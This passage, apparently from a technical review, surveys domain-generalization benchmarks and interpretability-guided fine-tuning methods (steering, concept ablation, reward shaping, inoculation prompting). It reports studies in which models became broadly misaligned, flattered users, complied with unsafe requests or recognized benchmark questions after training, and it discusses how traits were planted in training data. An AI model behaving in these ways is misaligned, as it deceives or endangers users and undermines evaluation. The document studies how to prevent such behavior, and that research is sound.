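In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a regularity that may explain many of these ties. They tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks, on data like their training data and on shifted data. They then transformed both accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations (50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1). On many pairs of datasets, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line. The fit ($R^2$) was 0.996 between ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and a later recreation of its test set, and 0.984 on the satellite images from WILDS. On iWildCam it was 0.881 for pretrained models but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

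Changing a model's regularization, training length or amount of data usually moved it along the line but not off it. If a new training method also only moves models along the line, it can't beat a plainly trained model that is equally accurate on familiar data. A penalty that lowers accuracy on familiar data should then lower it on the target too, which is the pattern Sener and Koltun described.

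Miller and colleagues derive such a line in a simple model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input follows $\mathcal N(y\mu,\sigma^2 I)$ in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the mean $\mu$ by $\alpha$, adds $\beta$ times a random unit vector $\Delta$, and multiplies the noise level $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. For any linear classifier that does not depend on $\Delta$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

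$$\Big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})-\tfrac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}})\Big|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The right side shrinks as $d$ grows, because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one and so hardly affects the classifier. If $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$ and $d$ is very large, a classifier with 95 percent accuracy on familiar data will have about 87.5 percent under the shift, and one with 80 percent will have about 72, so their ranking doesn't change.

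The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. Reversing the backgrounds of the cows and camels violates this assumption, because it changes the feature that plain training favors. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can fail to hold if someone chooses the direction of the shift with knowledge of the classifiers.

The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy also breaks down on some real data. On Camelyon17, models with 95 percent accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent at the new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found a reversed relation there in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through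 the data. In nearly all cases, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern disappears when all ten networks are plotted together and every model has trained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it.

Teney and colleagues found similar trade-offs, to different extents, on four of five further datasets. When such a trade-off exists, selecting models by pooled validation will miss the ones that perform best on the target. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make out-of-distribution accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises.

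### Whether the benchmarks could reward these methods

When accuracy on the target distribution rises in line with accuracy on the training distribution, models that use every available correlation also do best on the target. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude that such a benchmark can't measure the benefit of removing spurious features. They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal a model's reliance on those features, and prove that benchmarks meeting these conditions should not show a strong positive relation between the two accuracies. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined do show this relation.

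In the blurry photograph example, the fog is a target of this kind. A method that discards the background does worse than plain training on the fog but much better on the coast. If a benchmark contains only targets like the fog, a method's failure to beat plain training on it is little evidence of how the method would do on the coast.

Targets like the coast exist in real data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. To find more such tests, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change a correlation.

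Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can do better on a shifted test set as a whole and still do worse on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets on which the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy reverses. Some of the subsets they found contain more than half of the test set. A search for examples with a given property will always turn up a few by chance, so the size of the subsets and the content their images share matter more than their existence. The search tested whether harmful spurious features might be rare, and whether removing them would therefore seldom help, given that the positive relation holds on so many of the shifts that WILDS takes from practice.

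Unsuitable benchmarks explain only part of the failure. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports experiments with planted spurious features whose link to the label reverses in the target domain, a kind of test that ought to favor the methods. Yet the methods beat plain training significantly only when the planted correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained without the planted feature.

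### Weight averaging

Some changes did beat DomainBed's plain training by several points, and the most reliable of them keeps the same objective. A training run produces a sequence of weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$, and researchers normally keep one member of it. Weight averaging instead keeps

$$\bar\theta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t .$$

SWAD, which Cha and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages the model's weights over an interval of training steps, which it selects using validation loss on the training domains. A simpler version averages the weights from every step after an initial period.

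It isn't obvious that an average of weights should work at all, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. But if the $\theta_t$ lie close together, a first-order expansion around $\bar\theta$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x,\theta_t)\approx f(x,\bar\theta)+\nabla_\theta f(x,\bar\theta)^\top\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\theta_t-\bar\theta)=f(x,\bar\theta),$$

since the deviations from an average sum to zero. The averaged network therefore behaves roughly like a committee of all the networks along the way, at the cost of running one. Researchers also point out that averaging tends to find flat regions of the loss, where a small disturbance does little harm, and that it keeps the weights nearer to their pretrained values. Nobody has cleanly separated these explanations.

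*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* gives the broadest evidence. It compares ten methods starting from three sets of pretrained weights. SWAD ranked first with each set, beating plain training by 3.3, 3.3 and 2.0 points on average over five datasets.

A related technique, the model soup, averages the weights of networks fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model. DiWA, a version for domain generalization, does better than SWAD on DomainBed's photographs and drawings but needs many more training runs.

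### A stronger baseline

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) tested how well plain training could do with all of its ordinary settings improved. They trained until accuracy on validation data from the training domains stopped rising, then trained again for the same length on all the data, including the validation data. Before training the whole network, they fitted the new classification layer alone so that its random initial values wouldn't disturb the pretrained features. They also averaged weights and started from better pretrained ones. They used domain labels only to draw equally many examples from each domain.

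The table gives average target accuracy with a ResNet-50 over the five DomainBed datasets without digits.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 64.5 |
| SWAD | 66.9 |
| DiWA | 68.0 |
| SWAD with MIRO, which keeps features close to the pretrained ones | 68.1 |
| ERM++ | 68.9 |
| ERM++ with MIRO | 69.4 |

Weight averaging contributes the most to ERM++, and removing it lowers the score by 3.0 points. The better starting weights account for 1.3 points and the second round of training on all the data for 1.2. Without the better starting weights, ERM++ scores 67.6 percent, slightly below SWAD with MIRO, so it needs them to beat every competitor. Teterwak and colleagues compared several sets of starting weights by their accuracy on the target domains, which is a mild form of oracle selection.

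Other methods also add less to the improved baseline, ERM++. DiWA added 3.8 points to the old version of plain training but only 0.4 to ERM++. Longer training, more data and a simpler form of averaging can apparently provide much of the gain that DiWA seemed to offer.

### Pretraining and the unseen domain

Starting weights matter even more for vision transformers, a newer type of image network. ERM++ averaged 65.3 percent with a transformer that started from ImageNet weights. It averaged 76.9 percent with weights from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images, and 78.6 percent with weights from DINOv2, trained on 142 million unlabeled images. These gains are much larger than those from any change to the training objective.

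But pretraining on so much web data may already have included the target domain. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, for 200 random images from each benchmark. They found copies of 7.5 to 9 percent of the images from PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, but none from Terra Incognita, VLCS or two medical and satellite datasets. Starting from CLIP instead of a ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of ERM++ from 74.7 to 85.9 percent on Office-Home, but only from 48.1 to 48.2 percent on the satellite images. Overlap can't be the only explanation, because DINOv2 reached 54.8 percent on the same satellite images.

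Deleting copies of the test images from web data does not remove the test domain. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the web data may still include thousands of other sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call this domain contamination in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labeled 19,000 web pictures by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Renditions made up at least 7.9 percent of a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, or about 16 million pictures, compared with at least 0.4 percent of ImageNet's training set. An earlier attempt to clean the web data had removed close matches to the test images but left most of the renditions.

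Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models on 57 million natural photographs only. These models did much worse on renditions than CLIP models usually do. A good part of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize from photographs to drawings therefore came from training on drawings.

The problem existed before web-scale training. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning a whole network, pretrained on ImageNet's labeled photographs, with training only its last layer. On Office-Home, training only the last layer scored higher, at 67.9 percent against 65.5. On the sketches in PACS, which are very different from ImageNet's photographs, it scored far lower, at 45.9 percent against 77.1. They infer that scores on photograph-like targets mostly reflect the pretraining, and recommend starting from weights pretrained without labels.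 With such weights, fine-tuning the whole network scored higher on Office-Home too, at 57.3 percent against 43.4. This reversal is only limited evidence of reduced leakage, because features learned without labels often need more adjustment before a single layer can use them.

Changing the pretrained weights also changed the ranking of methods. RSC and CORAL beat plain training by 2.2 and 2.1 points with a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, but by only 0.2 and 0.1 points with a vision transformer also pretrained without labels. With the transformer, the methods in second to seventh place were within 0.4 points of each other, so their order means little. Still, the ResNet-50 results suggest that strong supervised pretraining can hide some differences between methods.

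CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two vectors, which point in similar directions when the two match. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured this agreement between each test image and its label before any fine-tuning. It predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than whether the web data contained a similar picture. They then discarded the images with the lowest scores, where many labels were wrong, and the highest, where the label often appeared as text in the picture. They divided the remaining images in the five datasets into those with high and low agreement.

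| Training | Accuracy, high agreement (%) | Accuracy, low agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Weight averaging | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| Weight averaging with MIRO | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Fine-tuning that includes target data | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Plain fine-tuning made CLIP worse on both groups of images, so part of the advantage of weight averaging and MIRO must come from preserving what the network learned in pretraining. But both methods also improved on the original CLIP where agreement was low, which preservation alone can't explain.

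The low-agreement images are also harder in themselves, since even a model trained on target data drops from 91.0 to 75.8 percent. A fairer measure is the gap between the best method and that model, which is 18.6 points for low agreement. Nearly two thirds of this gap comes from the camera-trap dataset Terra Incognita, where the best combination scored 24.9 percent and the model trained on target data scored 83.2. On Office-Home the difference was only 1.9 points. Web-scale pretraining has nearly closed the gap on some older benchmarks, but the problem that Beery and colleagues described in 2018 remains largely unsolved in these tests.

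### Labels that identify the shift

Weight averaging and ERM++ are improved versions of plain training. Pretraining adds data, which may or may not resemble the target data. Group labels add more specific information by identifying which feature the model might wrongly rely on.

The online comments in WILDS, a dataset called CivilComments, are the clearest example. The task is to recognize toxic comments, and plain training often learns to associate toxicity with the mention of certain groups of people. Every training comment has a label for whether it mentions any of eight identities, such as female or Muslim. The score is the lowest rate of correct answers on toxic or harmless comments that mention one of them. Group DRO, which minimizes the largest loss of any group,

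$$\min_f\ \max_{G}\ R_G(f),$$

raised that score from 56.0 to 70.0 percent. CORAL and IRM also gained about 10 points, so some of the benefit may come from using the labels at all. And every identity occurs in the training data, which makes this an easier problem than an unseen domain.

What group DRO learns depends on the choice of groups. In the example of the blurry photographs, if the groups are the two countries, the background rule has error rates of 20 and 10 percent and the shape rule has 25 percent in both, so group DRO learns the background rule. If the groups are instead the four combinations of animal and background, the background rule gets every cow on sand wrong. Its worst error rate is then 100 percent, so group DRO learns the shape rule. The pictures are the same in both cases, but the second grouping adds the information that background is the feature to worry about. This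 may be why group DRO succeeds on CivilComments and does poorly when its groups are cameras or hospitals.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs fewer such labels. A developer trains a network with plain training, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a small set in which every group is equally common. With 100 blurry pictures of each combination of animal and background, the background would predict the animal correctly half the time, and the shape would do so 75 percent of the time. The new layer should therefore rely on shape, as long as the frozen layers still represent it. A concept direction provides similar information for a language model, because a developer uses it to specify which feature the model should not rely on.

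Methods that seem to work without group labels often use them for model selection. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with more weight on the first one's mistakes. It ignores group labels during training, but researchers usually tune it on the accuracy of the worst labeled group. When Gourabathina and colleagues withheld that information in a test on heart patients' records, it performed much worse than plain training.

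Their own method, MARLA, also starts from a plainly trained model. It gives more weight to held-out examples whose correct label the model considers unlikely, finds the few directions in the model's features along which those examples vary most, and learns a small correction to the outputs along these directions. Without any group labels, it raised accuracy in the worst group by 0.9 points on the heart records and by 6.1 points, from 72.1 percent, on intensive care records. It had the best result on five of seven datasets. The gains are useful, but all the groups were present in training, and MARLA can only correct mistakes that show up in the held-out examples.

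Group labels can also leave out a group that matters. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any population with at least two groups contains one whose omission from group DRO has one of two consequences. Either plain training is already an optimal solution for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution has a higher loss on the omitted group than plain training does. The proof doesn't imply that every omission causes harm, but it shows that protecting the labeled groups may not protect an unlabeled one.

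## Demonstrations that internal features can change what fine-tuning teaches

Group labels are useful when someone already knows which feature a model should not rely on. A developer who knows this about a language model can also use the model's activations. If malice corresponds to a direction in activation space, the developer can add the direction during fine-tuning, remove it, or penalize answers that score high on it. Most experiments of this kind use traits that the researchers put into the training data.

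### Preventive steering

Chen and colleagues proposed preventive steering in 2025, using directions they call persona vectors. A persona vector $v$ is a difference between two mean activations, like the malice direction that Kaczér and colleagues computed. For example, if activations had only two entries and averaged $(1.6, 2.3)$ over evil answers and $(1.0, 1.5)$ over good ones, $v$ would be $(0.6, 0.8)$. Developers compute one vector per layer and usually keep the one with the strongest steering effect, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Shifting the Gradient*, by Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), studies how steering affects training.

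During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the activation $h$ at every token:

$$h'=h+\epsilon v .$$

For $h=(2,1)$ and a strength of $\epsilon=5$, the result is $(2,1)+(3,4)=(5,5)$. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

We can see the effect on the weights by splitting $h$ into a part along $v$ and a part along the perpendicular direction $u=(0.8,-0.6)$. The original activation is $2v+u$, and steering with a strength of 5 makes it $7v+u$. Suppose the training answers are malicious, and the model would predict them best with a component of 6 along $v$. Without steering, fine-tuning changes the weights until the model's own component is 6. With a strength of 4, the total is already 6, so there is nothing to learn along $v$. With a strength of 5, the total is 1 too high, so training lowers the model's own component from 2 to 1. When the vector is then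 removed, the model has less of the trait than it had before fine-tuning.

Real training adjusts millions of weights, and the loss depends on much more than one direction. Still, several measurements by Grant and colleagues fit this picture. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on strongly malicious answers and computed the direction in which gradient descent would move its activations. Without steering, this direction had a cosine of 0.012 with the evil vector, so training was increasing the trait. With the vector added at a strength of 2, the cosine was −0.021. After training with the vector, a judge model rated the evilness of the answers at 33.3 out of 100, compared with 91.7 after plain fine-tuning. A random vector of the same length left 98 percent of the trait in place. A model that had already learned the trait scored 61 points lower after further training with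 the vector than after further training without it.

Grant and colleagues tested whether the gradient along $v$ causes the trait by manipulating that gradient directly, without steering. When they forced it to reduce the trait, one pass through the malicious data produced a score of 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they forced it to increase the trait, even ordinary data produced a score of 97.7, although the answers became much less coherent. But when they deleted the gradient's component along $v$, the score was 89.6, almost the same as for plain fine-tuning. A model can evidently learn the trait without a gradient along this direction.

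Steering doesn't work equally well for all traits. Steering with a hallucination vector reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Steering can also suppress harmless lessons. When the malicious answers were written in capital letters, plain fine-tuning taught the model to use capitals 99.4 percent of the time, but steering against evil reduced this to 50.8 percent. Chen and colleagues favored preventive steering because it preserved the model's abilities, but *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that they did not check whether the model still refused harmful requests.

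### Concept ablation

Concept ablation removes the concept from the activations during training instead of adding more of it. For a vector $v$ of length 1,

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v .$$

With the same numbers, $h\cdot v=2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2$, so $h'=(2,1)-(1.2,1.6)=(0.8,-0.6)$, which is just the perpendicular part $u$. Any other activation with the same perpendicular part, such as $7v+u$, also becomes $(0.8,-0.6)$, so later layers can't recover how strong the concept was. After steering, by contrast, activations that differed along $v$ still differ.

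Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe a version that removes several directions at once. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors for those directions, the operation is

$$h'=h-QQ^\top h .$$

Training backpropagates through this subtraction, so the gradients have no component along the removed directions either. As with steering, the developer stops applying the subtraction after training.

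The directions come from comparing a model's activations with and without the unwanted training. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations differ most, and a person or another model reads the texts that activate each one and decides whether it represents the unwanted concept. Riché and colleagues had a model rate up to five directions in each of three layers on a scale from 0 to 100, and removed those that scored at least 70. The choice of what to remove therefore depends on an interpretation, which can be wrong.

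Another risk is that the weights could still encode a trait in directions that nobody ablated. In the deleted-gradient experiment, blocking one direction in the gradient hardly slowed the learning of the evil trait, though ablation does more because it also removes the concept from the activations that later layers receive.

Ablation can also remove something the model needs. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) shows this in models that predict patient deaths from clinical text. Ablating sparse autoencoder features related to artifacts in the text improved predictions, while ablating the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The benefit therefore depends on which features the developer ablates, and here the developer had a good idea of what should and shouldn't predict death.

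### Shaping the reward and filtering the data

After supervised fine-tuning, many companies continue training the model with a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good answer $y$ is for prompt $x$. The reward often comes from preference data, where each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer. If people tend to choose flattering answers, the model can learn to flatter.

Reward shaping subtracts a score for the unwanted concept:

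$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y).$$

The score $s$ can be the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature, the projection of the activations onto a concept direction, or the output of a probe (a small classifier trained on activations). $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score is penalized. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 3 and a flattery score of 1, while a plain answer has a reward of 2.5 and a score of 0. With $\lambda=1$, the rewards become 2 and 2.5, so training favors the plain answer. A negative $\lambda$ would encourage flattery.

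Data filtering uses the same score to decide what the model trains on. A developer can leave out whole high-scoring examples or only the high-scoring tokens. Token filtering wastes less data, but it relies on the concept being in particular words.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting needs no access to the model's internals. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it in *Inoculation Prompting* with short math problems whose answers they rewrote in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. In a second run, every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals, though less than after the first run.

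Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising. The model already assigns Spanish a high probability when the instruction is present, so training does little to make it speak Spanish in general. The capitals remain surprising, so training still teaches the model to use them.

If this is right, the content of the instruction should matter, and it does. For models trained on insecure code, instructions describing malice or subtle coding errors reduced emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the errors did not. In another experiment, researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish whenever its system prompt was "You are Bob." Afterwards, that sentence protected the model from learning to answer in Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. The same procedure had a weaker effect when the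 learned association was between "Alice" and capital letters.

This explanation also applies to an earlier result by Betley and colleagues. Their models did not become misaligned on the standard questions when the user in the training data had asked for insecure code. The request already explained the bad code, as an inoculation prompt would.

The method depends on a prompt that brings out the trait before training. Riché and colleagues point out that this is unreliable for behavior the model refuses to show or can't yet produce. Their alternative, the inoculation adapter, is a small set of extra weights trained to make the model show the trait. The developer attaches the adapter during fine-tuning, keeps its weights frozen, and removes it afterwards. Tan and colleagues also found that after training with the prompting method, other prompts could bring out the suppressed trait.

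### The theory of explaining away

Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering, reward shaping, filtering and inoculation prompting are versions of one operation. Their argument starts from the usual objective in reward training, which is to get the highest average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible model is then

$$\pi_*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

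This formula is called an exponential tilt because it multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with that answer's reward.

They then treat the reward as a combination of concepts, such as correctness and politeness. If there are $k$ concepts and $c_i(x,y)$ is a classifier's score for how strongly the answer expresses concept $i$, training changes the probability of each answer by a product of these scores:

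$$\frac{\pi_*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\ \propto\ \big[c_1(x,y)\,c_2(x,y)\cdots c_k(x,y)\big]^{1/\beta}.$$

Explaining away an unwanted concept means arranging the training so that its factor drops out of the product.

Suppose a model gives four kinds of answers equally often: correct and flattering, only correct, only flattering, and neither. The reward multiplies the weight of correct answers by 4 and that of flattering answers by 2, so the four kinds end up in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. Correct answers rise from 50 to 80 percent, and flattering ones from 50 to 67 percent. Without the flattery factor, the ratio is 4 : 4 : 1 : 1, so correct answers still rise to 80 percent, but flattering ones stay at 50 percent.

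Bhalla and colleagues derive the product by assuming that the rewarded behaviors are statistically independent. Suppose instead that the starting model flatters in 80 percent of its correct answers and 20 percent of its incorrect ones. Removing the flattery factor now leaves flattery at

$$\frac{0.4\times4+0.1}{0.4\times4+0.1\times4+0.1+0.4}=\frac{1.7}{2.5}=68\text{ percent}.$$

Flattery rises from 50 to 68 percent even though nothing rewards it directly, because the reward for correctness favors answers that also flatter. A developer could raise $\lambda$ to reduce flattery further, but this would also reduce the share of correct answers.

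For steering and prompting, Bhalla and colleagues measure how much more likely an answer becomes when the developer supplies the concept:

$$A(x,y)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x,\text{ with the concept supplied})-\log\pi_0(y\mid x).$$

They apply it to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Let $\Delta_\theta$ measure how far training has moved the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and let $\Delta A$ be the difference in $A$ between the two answers. The loss on the pair is

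$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta+\lambda\,\Delta A\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

At the start of training, $\Delta_\theta=0$. If the concept explains none of a pair's preference, the gradient is proportional to $1-\sigma(0)=0.5$. If the concept already explains the preference, with $\lambda\,\Delta A=2$, the gradient is proportional to $1-\sigma(2)\approx0.12$. The second pair therefore has about a quarter of the first pair's influence.

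The measurements by Grant and colleagues support this account for inoculation prompting but only partly for steering. If supplying a concept explains it away, the model should predict the training answers better, so the loss should fall. Evil prompts did lower the loss, from 3.70 to 3.36. The evil steering vector lowered it only at strengths up to about 1. At a strength of 2, the vector raised the loss to 3.97, about as much as a random vector did. Yet the protection kept improving at higher strengths, with the trait score after training falling from 63.3 at a strength of 1 to 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9.

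The two-number example suggests why. A steering strength of 4 would account for the trait exactly, but a strength of 5 makes the total too high. This raises the loss, so training reduces the model's own share of the trait. Strong preventive steering therefore appears to train the model against the trait rather than only keeping it from learning the trait.

### Traits planted in the training data

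Bhalla and colleagues tested four of the operations on Llama-3.1-8B, using Dolci, a public collection of training data from the Allen Institute for AI. They planted one trait at a time. For supervised fine-tuning, they rewrote 87,000 answers, about 5 percent of the total, to show the trait. For the preference stage, they replaced 13,680 pairs, also about 5 percent, with new ones in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected answer was neutral. They then repeated the preference stage with each operation, keeping the other DPO settings the same.

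They computed each concept direction as a difference of means, using a separate set of synthetic answers. On 200 held-out prompts, they checked how well each direction detected its trait and how strongly it could steer a model toward that trait. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect.

| Planted trait | Appearance in the answers | Detection (F1) | Steering toward the trait (0 to 2) |
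|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | The word "goblin" throughout an explanation | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Cheerfulness | An upbeat tone with exclamation marks | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Conflict avoidance | No position on contested questions | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Formality | Bureaucratic language | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Overconfidence | Sweeping claims without any doubt | 0.97 | 1.60 |

All the directions detect their traits almost perfectly, but they vary widely in how well they steer. For example, the direction for conflict avoidance detects evasive answers, but steering with it hardly makes a model evasive. So a high detection score is weak evidence that a direction will be useful for steering during training, though it may be enough for reward shaping or filtering.

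Planting worked for all five traits. In the goblin experiment, half of the model's answers on a set of reasoning tasks mentioned goblins. Preventive steering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting substantially reduced the traits compared with unprotected training, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. Token filtering was less reliable for cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality and overconfidence. Those traits are spread over whole answers, so deleting the highest-scoring words leaves much of the tone in place. Goblins are easier to filter because the trait consists mostly of one word.

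Since each comparison used the same data and settings, the reduction is good evidence that these interventions change what a model learns. Planting a trait also makes the effect easier to judge, because the researchers know how the model behaves without it. If the methods had failed here, there would be little reason to try them on anything harder.

But the researchers knew the trait in advance, could generate as many examples of it as they wanted, and measured that same trait. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to write both the planted answers and the answers that defined the directions, which probably made the directions fit the planted traits unusually well. The experiment resembles a test on Colored MNIST in which the method's designers already know that color is the spurious feature.

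When the shift is unknown, the developer lacks this information. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. An instruction describing a malicious assistant largely prevented this, but a developer looking at the harmless data would have had no obvious reason to write one. Preventing malice in that experiment also doesn't show that the model is safe from other changes nobody has thought to measure.

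*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to avoid the need to know the spurious concept in advance. It identifies the spurious direction from how fine-tuning changes the weights, then alters the gradients so that the model can keep using the concept where it helps. The method could reveal a direction that a developer had not considered. But whether a direction is spurious depends on the target domain, so it can't be determined from the training data without a further assumption.

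### Unwanted lessons in a real preference dataset

Bhalla and colleagues also looked for unwanted lessons that nobody had planted, in the roughly 260,000 preference pairs of Dolci. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features and grouped features that tend to be active together. For each group of features $m$ and each pair $i$, they computed a score $u_{i,m}$ that is positive when the features are more active in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. They then compared a subset $B_k$ of the data, such as pairs about religion, with the rest:

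$$\Delta_{k,m}=\mathbb E_{i\in B_k}[u_{i,m}]-\mathbb E_{i\notin B_k}[u_{i,m}].$$

A large positive value suggests that these pairs teach the model to express the concept more often. Subtracting the average over the rest of the data corrects for general differences, for example if chosen answers are usually longer.

Across groups of features, the predictions explained 90 percent of the variance in how the model's answers changed after preference training. A second version of the method, which looks for changes tied to particular kinds of prompts, explained 58 percent. But both tests used prompts from Dolci itself, so they measure how well the method predicts behavior on familiar data.

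Some of the discoveries held up in separate tests. The analysis indicated that part of Dolci rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests on safety benchmarks after preference training. A developer who looked only at overall helpfulness could have missed this.

To test how precise the interventions were, Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time: bold type, dashes, emojis, horizontal rules or tables. A text search can count these without a judge. Reward shaping and token filtering did best overall and mostly preserved accuracy on reasoning tasks. But an intervention against one habit usually reduced the others too, as expected when concepts are not independent. Many of the directions and probes seemed to measure decorative formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific but removed less of the habit,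 perhaps because each feature covered only some of the contexts where the habit occurs.

The refusal experiments used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the reported results omit it.

Steering the chosen answers toward refusal also worked poorly at first, and the trained models responded less to the refusal direction than before. The training data rewarded compliance, and the models may have learned to compensate for the added vector. Results improved when Bhalla and colleagues added the refusal direction while the model processed rejected answers, some of which were refusals. The added direction then accounts for the data's preference against refusing, so training teaches the model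 less of it. The success of steering therefore depended on a choice they made after seeing the first version fail.

Reward shaping made Llama-3.1-8B steadily more playful as the weight $\lambda$ increased, but accuracy on reasoning tasks fell roughly in proportion. Reward shaping barely reduced sycophancy, even at large values of $\lambda$ that lowered accuracy. The model was already sycophantic before preference training, and the preference data contained few clear examples of sycophancy beyond some physics questions.

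The hardest cases were four narrow behaviors that the analysis had found in Dolci: flattering users who propose physics theories, writing questionable fan fiction, recognizing which benchmark a question comes from, and adding invented links to answers on sensitive subjects. Preference training increased all four. The best intervention for each behavior reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. These results may overstate the effects, because each comes from the best of several interventions.

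The fan fiction results suggest one reason for the difficulty. Bhalla and colleagues removed matching examples from the preference data, but preference training still increased the behavior somewhat. They then found many more such examples in the data for the earlier supervised stage. Other preference pairs may have strengthened a behavior the model had already learned there, and filtering only the preference data would not prevent that.

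## Trials against simpler ways of controlling generalization

Many experiments on interpretability-guided fine-tuning compare it with fine-tuning that has no safeguard. Early papers on domain generalization had a similar weakness, because they often compared a new method with poorly tuned plain training. A developer who wants to prevent emergent misalignment can also use methods that need no concept direction, such as penalizing large changes to the model or mixing ordinary examples into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues presented a comparison of both kinds of method at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

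### Four harmful datasets and five kinds of safeguard

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on four harmful datasets. One is the insecure code from Betley and colleagues, and the other three contain ordinary questions about law, medicine and security with subtly harmful answers. They trained each model on 5,400 examples using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

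They measured broad misalignment with the eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. They also measured how often a model gave misaligned answers to 30 held-out questions from the field it was trained on, and how well it learned harmless tasks.

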